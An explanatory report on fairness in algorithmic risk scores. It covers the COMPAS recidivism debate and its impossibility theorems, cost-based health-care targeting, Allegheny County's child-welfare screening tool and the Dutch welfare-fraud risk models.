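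ProPublica's data file contained too many reoffenders. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the error and puts the overall two-year reoffending rate at 36.2 percent, down from 45.1 percent. The error affects the last row of the table but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, and it doesn't settle the dispute in either side's favor.

Black defendants' longer criminal records don't explain the whole gap either. Among people who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a score above 4 were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. They were still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. The error rates were also unequal at a threshold of 7, which some critics thought ProPublica should have used.

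### Why the measures conflict

If 500 of 1,000 defendants will reoffend and a tool misses 40 percent of them, it correctly flags the other 300. If 60 percent of everyone it flags will reoffend, it must flag 500 people in total, including 200 who will not. Those 200 are 40 percent of the 500 defendants who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40 percent.

In a second group of 1,000 people, only 300 will reoffend. An equally good tool flags 180 of them, and they again make up 60 percent of everyone flagged, so the tool flags 300 people in total, including 120 who will not reoffend. Those 120 are among 700 people who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is only about 17 percent. In both groups, 60 percent of flagged people reoffend and the tool misses 40 percent of reoffenders, but a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

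Chouldechova writes the relationship as a formula. Let *p* be the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. Then

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have different base rates of reoffending and a risk score has the same positive predictive value for both, the groups can't also have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The base rates in Broward County were 51 and 39 percent, so a score with equal predictive value had to differ between the groups in at least one of these error rates.

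A builder can still choose where the inequality falls. Suppose the white defendants' figures stay as they are in the table, and the builder can adjust only the figures for Black defendants:

- To equalise the false positive rate and the meaning of a flag, the tool would have to miss almost 70 percent of Black reoffenders.
- To equalise the false negative rate and the meaning of a flag, it would have to flag about 38 percent of harmless Black defendants, compared with 23 percent of harmless white ones.
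- To equalise both error rates, it would have to let a flag mean different things: about 70 percent of flagged Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 59 percent of flagged white defendants.

Chouldechova thinks the last option may be best in some cases. A court could do this by setting a higher threshold for Black defendants than for white ones, which many people would call discrimination.

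Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion theorem about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They showed that a tool can meet three conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates of reoffending. The conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that people who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that people who won't reoffend also have the same average score in both groups.

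The proof is short. In a group with base rate *p*, let *y* be the average score of those who will reoffend and *x* the average score of those who won't, with scores written as probabilities. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to its base rate, so

*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*, which gives *x* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*).

The other two conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, this is possible only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, meaning every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. No real tool is nearly that accurate. If the base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions, most easily by giving everybody the same score, but that wouldn't help a judge. Even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal base rates.

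Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan note that the theorem also applies to risk scores set by people. A judge who sorts defendants into safe and dangerous has a false positive rate for each group, and Chouldechova's formula applies to those rates. ProPublica compared Black defendants with white ones but did not compare COMPAS with Broward's judges, so its figures are not evidence of whether the judges would have been fairer without the score. Anyone who calls a tool "less biased" than a judge has to say by which measure, because the tool may be less biased by one measure and more biased by another.

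### Which measure to choose

The main argument for calibration is that it lets a judge interpret a score the same way regardless of the defendant's race. If a 7 meant a 60 percent risk for Black defendants and a 45 percent risk for white ones, a judge would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. Specialists in educational and psychological testing have long used calibration as a standard test for bias.

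But calibration alone is a weak safeguard. A tool that gave every Black defendant in Broward a score of 0.51 and every white defendant a score of 0.39 would be perfectly calibrated, even though it based its scores only on race.

Northpointe said that the score served its customers, mainly judges, well. ProPublica answered that the score should be judged by its error rates, because things look very different to defendants wrongly marked as future criminals. Chouldechova shows how these error rates affect punishment. If a flag added ten months to a sentence, then at Broward's error rates Black defendants would serve about two months longer on average than white defendants, both among those who would reoffend and among those who would not.

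The argument from punishment is strongest when a flag hurts the person flagged. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, and someone who would not reoffend has much less to complain about if the flag brings an offer of treatment. In that case, the reoffenders whom the tool misses have the grievance, and in Broward it missed a larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones. It would therefore be odd to choose a fairness measure before knowing what the court will do with the score.

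Anyone testing a score for fairness must also choose which groups to compare. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race in Broward, but not by sex. ProPublica found that among people with a high score, 61.2 percent of men and 47.5 percent of women reoffended within two years. A judge who took a woman's high score at face value would overestimate her risk. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but the county didn't use it.

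A third measure, statistical parity, requires the tool to flag the same share of each group. Chouldechova thinks it suits hiring or university admissions, where the law may demand proportional numbers, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime.

Even people who agree on a measure can disagree about how to express a gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged when ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as flags, and three times as likely when it counted only high scores. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) describes a similar effect in tools that rank people for scarce help such as housing. When an agency strictly serves the highest-ranked people first, the ratio between two groups' chances of getting help can grow without limit as the help runs out. The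 difference in percentage points may still be small, and the agency could truthfully report either figure.

Northpointe chose what COMPAS predicts and the cutoff for a low score, and ProPublica chose the fairness test that made the tool front-page news. Neither was a public authority. Amsterdam's officials later had to choose a fairness measure themselves for a welfare-fraud tool.

### Lay people compared with COMPAS

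*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) tested an assumption behind the fairness dispute, that COMPAS predicts reoffending well, by asking members of the public to make the same predictions. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real Broward defendants, with details such as age, sex, current charge and criminal record. Participants guessed whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. On average they were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid concluded that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. They also found that a simple formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which used 137.

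*A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, by Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, points out that the participants had advantages judges don't have. The participants saw only facts known to predict crime, learned after every guess whether they had been right, and earned a $5 bonus for getting more than 65 percent correct. Judges have to pick out the useful facts from a thick file and rarely learn whether their predictions were right. Several of these critics work for the federal courts' administrative office and have spent their careers on risk assessment, so they are not neutral, though they say they have no ties to COMPAS or its vendor.

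A later study supported their objection. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and got almost the same result, with people right 64 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. They then asked participants to predict which defendants would be arrested for a violent crime, as only 11 percent were. COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time, and people were right 83 percent of the time with feedback. Without feedback, people were right only 60 percent of the time, because they kept overestimating the risk even though the researchers had told them the base rate.

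Anyone could match the 89 percent by predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime, so a better test is whether people and tools can rank defendants by risk. In one data set from a southwestern state, Lin and colleagues gave participants ten extra facts about each defendant, such as work history and drug use, and no feedback. The half of the defendants whom participants rated riskiest contained 58 percent of those who later went back to prison or jail, barely better than chance. The figure was 74 percent for the LSI-R, an established risk tool, and 80 percent for the researchers' own model.

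Bansak (2019) reanalyzed the original data in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* and found that participants also varied widely in accuracy, from 38 to 80 percent. A majority vote of 20 people raised accuracy to 67 percent, but a defendant normally gets one judge. The crowd was also overconfident. The share of participants who expected a defendant to reoffend was a poor guide to the actual probability. Ordinary statistical models gave more reliable probabilities, which a court needs if it wants to set its own threshold.

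These experiments support the use of formulas more than the use of COMPAS. With 137 questions, COMPAS should do much better than a formula with two inputs, but on Dressel and Farid's evidence it doesn't. The experiments also didn't test judges, although most of the bail judges who overruled a simple tool did worse than the tool.

### Arrests as a proxy for crime

COMPAS is supposed to predict who will commit another crime, but Broward's records only show whom the police arrested. If the police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, a Black defendant may be more likely than a white one to be arrested for the same behaviour. Part of the difference in base rates would then come from policing. This is a serious objection because the fairness measures only have to conflict when base rates differ.

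There is good reason to worry about minor offences, which make up most arrests. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, though Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Many crimes also never lead to an arrest. Chouldechova quotes FBI figures showing that the police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes.

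Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova calculated what would follow if Black and white defendants in Broward reoffended at the same rate. They assumed that the records were complete for Black defendants but that 12 in every 100 white defendants had reoffended without being caught. In most versions of the calculation, the racial gaps in error rates grow. If COMPAS had given all the uncaught white reoffenders low scores, it would have missed about 60 percent of white reoffenders, up from 48 percent. If it had flagged all of them, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 5 percent, down from 23 percent. No split of the uncaught reoffenders between low and higher scores shrinks both gaps. Equal reoffending rates would make it possible to build a tool that passes every fairness test, but COMPAS's tendency to give white defendants lower scores would then be an error.

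The distortion varies in direction. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines violent crimes that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. For murder and rape, arrest rates were similar for Black and white offenders within the same state. For assault and robbery, white offenders were generally more likely to be arrested, largely because police forces that dealt with a larger share of Black offenders made fewer arrests. The paper suggests that these forces may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data don't cover Florida or include unreported crimes.

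Arrest data therefore weaken both sides' figures, but they weaken Northpointe's defence more. Calibration against arrests shows that people with the same score are equally likely to be arrested. If the police arrest one group more readily than white people for the same behaviour, its members have committed fewer crimes than white defendants with the same score, and the tool is biased against them even though it passes Northpointe's test. Nobody can measure the size of this bias without knowing about unrecorded crimes. Researchers can only try out assumptions about those crimes, and *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) warns that unrealistic assumptions give a false sense of security.

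A court could use the violence score instead, since police have less discretion over arrests for violent crimes. But violent crimes are rare and hard to predict. ProPublica found that in Broward, only 20 percent of the people COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime were later arrested for one.

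## Child-welfare and health-care scores: what the tool is told to predict

Researchers could test COMPAS only against arrests, because nobody has a complete record of crimes. Health-care tools are easier to check because hospitals record both how ill patients are and how much their care costs. Researchers can therefore measure what happens when a tool predicts cost instead of illness.

### Cost in place of illness

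American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals buy software to help choose who gets one. Such software scores roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They used records from 2013 to 2015 on 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients, all of them insured.

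The software predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. The data included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward for the programme patients whose scores were in the top 3 percent, and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th percentile.

The tool predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The tool was fair by the calibration test that Northpointe's defenders used. But at the score that earned an automatic place, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

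This happened because the hospital system spends, on average, $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, lack of time for appointments because of jobs or childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors. Removing race from the inputs couldn't help, because the distortion was in the costs the software was told to predict, and predicting them more accurately would only reproduce the spending gap more closely.

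Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those the tool automatically put forward. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5 percent. That figure is a benchmark, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, and a real tool has to predict them.

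The researchers trained three new versions on the hospital's data, using the same method each time and changing only the outcome each was trained to predict. The table describes the patients each version placed in the top 3 percent. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of those selected |
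|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each version was best at predicting the outcome it was trained to predict, but none did badly on the other measures. A manager who looked only at accuracy could have defended any of them. Yet the share of selected patients who were Black nearly doubled between the first version and the last.

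Doctors made the final decision on enrolment, but they corrected very little of the bias that came from the choice of outcome. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Drawing names at random from patients with the same scores would have given 18.3 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9 percent. Enrolment also depended on matters outside the doctors' control, such as which practice a patient attended, so the figures don't show how good the doctors' judgment was.

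### Removal from home in place of harm

A bad proxy is harder to detect when nobody separately measures the outcome it stands for. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. According to the county's Department of Human Services, the county must investigate reports of abuse, including physical and sexual abuse. For other reports that involve a risk of harm, call screeners decide whether to send an investigator. They make more than 80 decisions a day, and since August 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has provided a score to help them.

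The Allegheny County Department of Human Services commissioned the tool. According to its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the department invited proposals in 2014, with support from a private foundation, and gave the contract to a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, with Emily Putnam-Hornstein, then at the University of Southern California. The team built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014 and could draw on 800 pieces of administrative data, according to the department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). The data included earlier contact with child welfare, use of public benefits, criminal justice records and mental-health treatment for everyone connected with a report.

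The department wants to know which children are in danger, but the tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. A judge can order removal only after somebody reports the family, a screener sends an investigator, and the investigator finds grounds for going to court. The records therefore count a child as safe if the family hides its violence well, and as having been in danger if a judge removes the child from a home that was merely poor.

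The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The department dropped that outcome, starting with the version it introduced in December 2018, because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. For example, a quarrelsome neighbour can phone the hotline many times. Removal is a better proxy because it requires more evidence, but it still depends on the agency's behaviour.

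The department now describes the score more by its aim than by what the software predicts. An older web page described the software more accurately, saying that the score predicts "future involvement in child welfare". On its current page, the department says the score predicts the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".

Screeners see a score from 1 to 20. If it is 18 or above and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screen shows a high-risk label instead of the number, and the default is to investigate. If the score is 12 or below and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. The investigators never see the score. The department's leaders have changed these rules over the years, partly in response to staff, so a public authority controls the objective, unlike at the hospital, where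 the manufacturer had chosen the outcome. Michael Santoro, a management professor, names Allegheny among his examples in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (2026). He argues that scrutiny should focus on who sets the objective, because a person who reviews outputs at the end of the process comes too late to change what the system optimises.

### The screeners compared with the tool

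A screener knows things that the score leaves out. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) includes one such case, described by a researcher who sat beside the screeners. A relative phoned to report a filthy house, cocaine use and an unsupervised one-year-old, and the parents' records showed past drug problems. But a worker who visited found the house clean, the mother a year sober and at home full-time, and the father employed, though he admitted to using drugs again. The family's old records, which the software uses, would be much the same whatever the worker found.

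Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, measured what screeners did with such knowledge. They compared 12,680 reports from the 19 months before the tool arrived with 10,946 from the first 17 months after, leaving out reports the county had to investigate. They also calculated which reports the county would have investigated if it had chosen only by highest score, at the same overall rate. The table gives the share of reports that led, or would have led, to an investigation. A poorer neighbourhood is one where at least 20 percent of households live below the poverty line.

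| | Reports with a Black child | All other reports | Poorer neighbourhoods | Other neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 68% | 59% | 66% | 61% |
| Screeners with the tool | 62% | 53% | 58% | 57% |
| Tool alone | 66% | 51% | 65% | 54% |

The tool alone would have produced a racial gap of 15 percentage points, while the screeners' gap was 9 points both before and after they got the tool. Screeners were about equally willing to follow the score whatever the child's race. Their gap was smaller than the tool's because of the other information they considered.

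They hadn't ignored the tool, either. The share of reports investigated rose from 65 to 77 percent among those that qualified for the tool's strongest warning, and fell from 61 to 49 percent among the rest. The county offered the family services in 17 percent of investigated reports, up from 14 percent.

A software fault let Fogliato and colleagues test whether screeners could catch the tool's mistakes. For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed wrong scores. Most of the errors were small, and only about 10 percent of cases were off by more than 5 points. When the displayed score was too low, screeners sent investigators more often than they did for correctly scored reports with the same true score, and those families were also more likely to be offered services afterwards. When the fault hid a warning, screeners investigated about as often as when the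 warning appeared.

Screeners did less well with false alarms. They investigated more often when a warning appeared by mistake, though there were only 41 such cases, too few for a firm conclusion. They needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a flagged report, which may have discouraged them from trusting their own judgment.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The fault did not affect reports at random, so the reports with scores that were too low may have been more alarming for reasons that any screener would notice. Screeners could still open the correct records. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed, and new screeners may depend on the score more. Still, these screeners seem to have improved their decisions by overruling the tool, whereas most of the bail judges who overruled theirs made worse decisions.

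### The county's reply

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services instead compares screeners who use the tool with screeners who don't, because it does not propose to let the tool decide alone. The department believes screeners do better with the tool, and it relies mainly on a 2023 paper by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* compares the gap between Black and white children before and after the tool was introduced, using reports the tool did not affect to check for other changes in the county. Among the highest-risk reports, the gap in investigation rates shrank from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Among investigated families, the gap in removal rates shrank from 4.3 to 1.2 points.

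Two of those three researchers built the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues published the study in an academic journal in July 2026. The department also cites similar results from a Stanford team that it hired as evaluators. The Stanford team's first evaluation, in 2019, was less encouraging. According to the summary in Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), part of the gain in accuracy faded, and the evaluators found no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes between racial groups.

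Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Fogliato and colleagues studied the first version of the tool, while the department's chart of investigation rates uses the third, from 2019 and 2020. The two analyses also measured different gaps. Fogliato's team compared all reports that involved a Black child with all other reports, while the department's main figure compares Black and white children with similarly high scores. If the tool decided alone, it would treat children with the same score identically, so the gap on the department's measure would be zero, even while the tool investigated far more Black families overall.

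Screeners could therefore have been harder on Black children than on white children with the same score, and the tool could have reduced that. Something similar happened in Larimer County, Colorado, where Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised trial of a comparable tool. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that access to the score reduced the excess of investigations of Black children among those at low risk. The trial also measured hospital treatment for injuries, which child-welfare officials do not decide. The department reports that the gap between Black and white children in such hospital stays fell by 56 percent. That is stronger evidence that these tools protect children than any figure on investigations or removals.

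But removals can mislead in the same way as arrests in the COMPAS data. Data on removals can't rule out that officials in the past removed Black children more readily than white children in equal danger. If they did, screeners who followed the score would pass that bias on.

Much of the evidence that officials were performing badly has the same weakness. The department points out that before it had the tool, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones, where "risk" means the tool's own estimate of the chance of removal. The department also cites a California study in which an algorithm was clearly better than a standard checklist at predicting what the agency would do: 74.9 percent of the children in the algorithm's riskiest group later went into foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group picked with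 the checklist.

Parents, lawyers and social workers in discussion groups told researchers that tools like this one spread surveillance and repeat existing racism. The department answers that the researchers had not shown participants the evidence of shrinking racial gaps, and that some of the complaints were about child welfare in general. The first point is fair, but a smaller gap between Black and white families is unlikely to satisfy someone who objects to how many poor families the county investigates. Critics in an Associated Press investigation, available on the Pulitzer Center's website, objected that the data come mostly from poor people, which the department's reply on race doesn't address either.

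The department is more open about its staff's doubts. It describes interviews with screeners who did not know what data the score used or how the tool weighed them. Some reran the tool with slightly different facts to find out, and some felt under pressure to follow the score. Caseworkers elsewhere appear to care less about such scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of their discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to fit the score.

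In October 2026 the department's website still described the tool as in use. In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union criticised it for producing higher investigation rates for Black families and, as *Incident 502* records, higher scores for households with disabled residents. A federal inquiry into disability discrimination has been open since 2022 without public findings, according to *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter hostile to such tools. The newsletter also quotes a federal notice offering $6 million for child-welfare agencies to pilot this kind of predictive software.

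### Goodhart's law

The hospital and the county both act on the top of a ranking, where a proxy is most misleading. This is one form of Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks an aim reasonably well tends to stop doing so once people use it to select cases or guide decisions.

Suppose a patient's cost has two parts, the patient's need for care, *n*, and how easily the patient gets care, *w*. Count both in dollars above or below the average, and assume that they are independent and follow bell curves. Among patients whose cost is *c* above average, the expected part due to easy access is

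*k* × *c*, where *k* = Var(*w*) / [Var(*n*) + Var(*w*)],

and Var is the variance, a measure of how widely each part varies between patients. If a quarter of the variation in costs comes from access, *k* is 0.25. A patient who costs $4,000 more than average then owes about $1,000 of that to easy access, and a patient who costs $40,000 more owes about $10,000 to it. The harder the hospital selects on cost, the further the chosen patients' costs overstate their need. Very ill people who struggle to get care drop out of the top group altogether.

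The same arithmetic explains the racial gap. If Black patients cost $1,801 less than equally ill white patients, a Black patient has to be ill enough to need another $1,801 of care to reach the cut-off. Predicting cost more precisely would not remove this difference.

A proxy can also get worse when people react to it. A mother who hears that the county's score uses records of drug treatment might avoid treatment. The county may also distort its own data. An agency that sends more investigators to high-scoring families will find grounds for removal in some of them, and the next version of the tool will learn from those removals. Few removals will come from low-scoring families whom nobody visits. The department limits this effect by hiding the score from investigators, but the investigation itself is enough to start the cycle.

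### Replacing an outcome, or an official's aim

Defenders of the tools can again argue that an objective written in code is easier to find and correct than an official's unwritten one.

The health-care case supports them. When Obermeyer and colleagues showed the manufacturer their results, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Together they tried having the software predict a different outcome, an index combining predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of it unchanged. At equal scores, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients fell 84 percent, from 48,772 to 7,758. A training course for doctors seems unlikely to have an effect that large. Allegheny County also found that its tool was predicting a poorly chosen outcome, and removed that outcome about two years after launch.

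But the researchers could find the fault only because they had the tool's inputs, predictions and objective, along with the patients' medical records. They stress that such access is rare. Companies usually keep this information secret. Before anyone checked, one choice of outcome had affected patients across the country, which no single doctor's prejudice could do. After the fault was found, the manufacturer cooperated voluntarily. Even with a better outcome to predict, someone still had to decide how much weight the new index gave to cost relative to health, which is a value choice.

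The defenders' argument also assumes that some database records a better outcome to predict. The hospital had diagnoses and blood tests, but Allegheny has no record of harm to children who never came to anyone's attention, and injuries treated in hospital cover only part of what the department is trying to prevent. The department could predict removals instead of repeat reports, but it could not predict harm itself. It has considered showing screeners several scores, each for a different outcome, instead of one. A screener could then see when a child was likely to be placed in foster care but unlikely to be hospitalized, though the department would still have to decide which of the two scores should trigger an investigation by default.

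## Welfare-fraud detection in the Netherlands

Like Allegheny County, two Dutch authorities controlled the objectives of their own risk models, which they used to look for welfare applications that might be wrong. The national benefits agency ran its model for more than six years, amid a scandal that brought down the government in 2021. Amsterdam tried to learn from that scandal by building a model meant to be fairer than its caseworkers, but abandoned it after a pilot.

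### Parents treated as fraudsters

Dutch parents can claim a benefit towards the cost of registered childcare, and in 2020 about 583,000 households received it. The benefits agency, which was then part of the tax authority, paid first and checked later. If it decided that parents had not been entitled to the money, they had to repay it, often long after they had spent it. In 2019 the press and parliament took up the cases of parents whom the agency had wrongly treated as fraudsters. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) puts their number at nearly 35,000. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The article is the fullest account of a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

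The agency used a risk model that discriminated, but fraud investigators also pursued parents based on tips and suspicions, and the size of the debts depended on how the agency applied the law. Even so, people often call the scandal algorithmic. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, for example, gives an algorithm "a leading role" in it.

From 2013, the investigators worked in a team called CAF, which brought together several departments of the tax authority to catch people who organised benefit fraud. They mostly looked at childcare providers. In the CAF-11 case, they suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and in 2014 the benefits agency stopped paying parents who used it, without first showing that each had done something wrong. The National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 of these families and concluded in 2017 that it had been disproportionately harsh. The parents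 had come under suspicion because of their choice of childminder, which did not require a risk score.

Officials looking for organised fraud also searched by nationality, as the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) describes in its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. An internal order form from July 2013 asked for the nationality of all applicants every month, so that officials could spot a surge in claims from one group. Nobody can tell how often they ran the search, because an employee deleted the queries, citing privacy rules. In two cases, officials followed up a fraud tip by requesting a list of all applicants of a particular nationality. The authority found these practices, which required only a database search, unlawful and discriminatory.

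The debts were large because the agency applied the law strictly. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose a whole year's benefit, even if the missing amount was small. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Some families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. If the agency also attributed a debt to intent or gross negligence, it could refuse the parents a personal repayment plan. For some periods it inferred intent or gross negligence from any debt above a certain amount, even though its own strictness had made the debts larger.

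### The agency's risk model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the agency ran its risk model every month on new and changed applications for childcare and rent benefits. It trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each application with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare, and produced a score between 0 and 1. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand and decided what the applicant would get, but they could not see which indicators had produced a high score. New applicants waited for their money during the check, while people who had asked for a change kept receiving the old amount.

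One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The agency's director told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that not having it raised the estimated risk, though never enough to produce a high score by itself. Foreign parents must live in the country lawfully to receive the benefit, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it rated a foreign parent who was entitled to the benefit as riskier than an otherwise identical Dutch one. The authority found this discriminatory, as well as unlawful, because the agency could have used less intrusive information. The agency had dropped the indicator in October 2018, but only because it no longer improved the predictions. In December 2021 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality.

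The model could still single out foreigners after citizenship was removed as an indicator. A government analysis in 2022 found that the age of the applicant's citizen service number also had a discriminatory effect, presumably because immigrants get their number later in life. The people selected for checks were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

### How much of the harm came from the model

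In December 2024 the benefits agency published *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study of what happened to people after the model selected them. The model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit, and staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of cases. The applications came from more than 80,000 people, about 5,500 of whom are officially recognised victims of the scandal. If some 35,000 parents were wrongly accused, the model selected only about one in six of them, and some of those may have been wrongly accused for reasons unrelated to the model.

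The agency also compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 that reached staff by other routes, for example because the family received a large benefit. Two professors checked the design and the results. There was no sign that staff had been harsher on people the model had selected. Before stopping a benefit, staff were legally required to remind anyone who had not fully answered their questions. In the childcare files, they did so in 71 of the 221 such cases selected by the model (32%) and in 14 of the 197 others (7%).

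This comparison is rough because the agency's own staff coded the files and the comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable. In the childcare files, 233 of the 600 people the model had selected were marked by staff for a manual check of every future change, compared with 186 of 600 in the comparison group. The study also left out the label for intent or gross negligence, because the files didn't show it. According to earlier figures, the agency attached that label after 12 percent of the model's childcare selections and 1 percent of its rent selections. The same model made both kinds of selection, so most of that difference probably came from the rules for each benefit.

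The study also doesn't show that the model was harmless. If staff were equally harsh with everyone they checked, a model that sent them more poor and foreign families still harmed those families by selecting them more often. The agency says it can no longer reconstruct whether the model was right to select a given person. No one tested whether officials would have selected people more fairly without it. "Algorithmic" therefore accurately describes one part of the scandal but is misleading for CAF-11 and the repayment rules, which would have ruined families without any software.

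### From parliament to the risk score

The agency's director said that the model was meant to catch mistakes before the money went out, which would spare parents large repayments later. But a 2013 parliamentary paper listed it among the government's measures against organised benefit fraud. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the model was originally supposed to find applications with a high chance of error, and that in practice the agency had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud. A parent who had misread a form could get the same score as a criminal, so officials could not tell from the score which of the two they were dealing with.

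The Dutch government wanted to recover benefit money before it had the model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) traces this aim to the 1980s and 1990s, when benefit fraud became a prominent political issue and the government tightened enforcement and penalties. Childcare benefit came under the same harsh regime when it was introduced in 2005. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, political choices led the tax agency to focus more on fraud from 2011, and the "Bulgarian fraud" case reinforced this. In that case, a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash.

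A parliamentary committee that questioned ministers and officials in 2020 blamed the cabinet, parliament and the courts as well as the agency. The model and the investigators both served an aim that elected politicians had set. This is a difficulty for the view that an objective may take a side as long as voters can remove the people who control it. Dutch voters had that power, but some parents had been in debt for years by the time the cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the prime minister's party won the election two months later.

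Since 2020 a separate organisation has been compensating recognised victims, generally with at least €30,000 each. In December 2024 it was still undecided whether people should also receive compensation because the model had selected them.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers checked the city's welfare applications for irregularities and could pass them to investigators, who had the power to demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. City councillors were also worried about the caseworkers, and asked the city government how it prevented bias in the handling of applications. It replied in a letter (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020).

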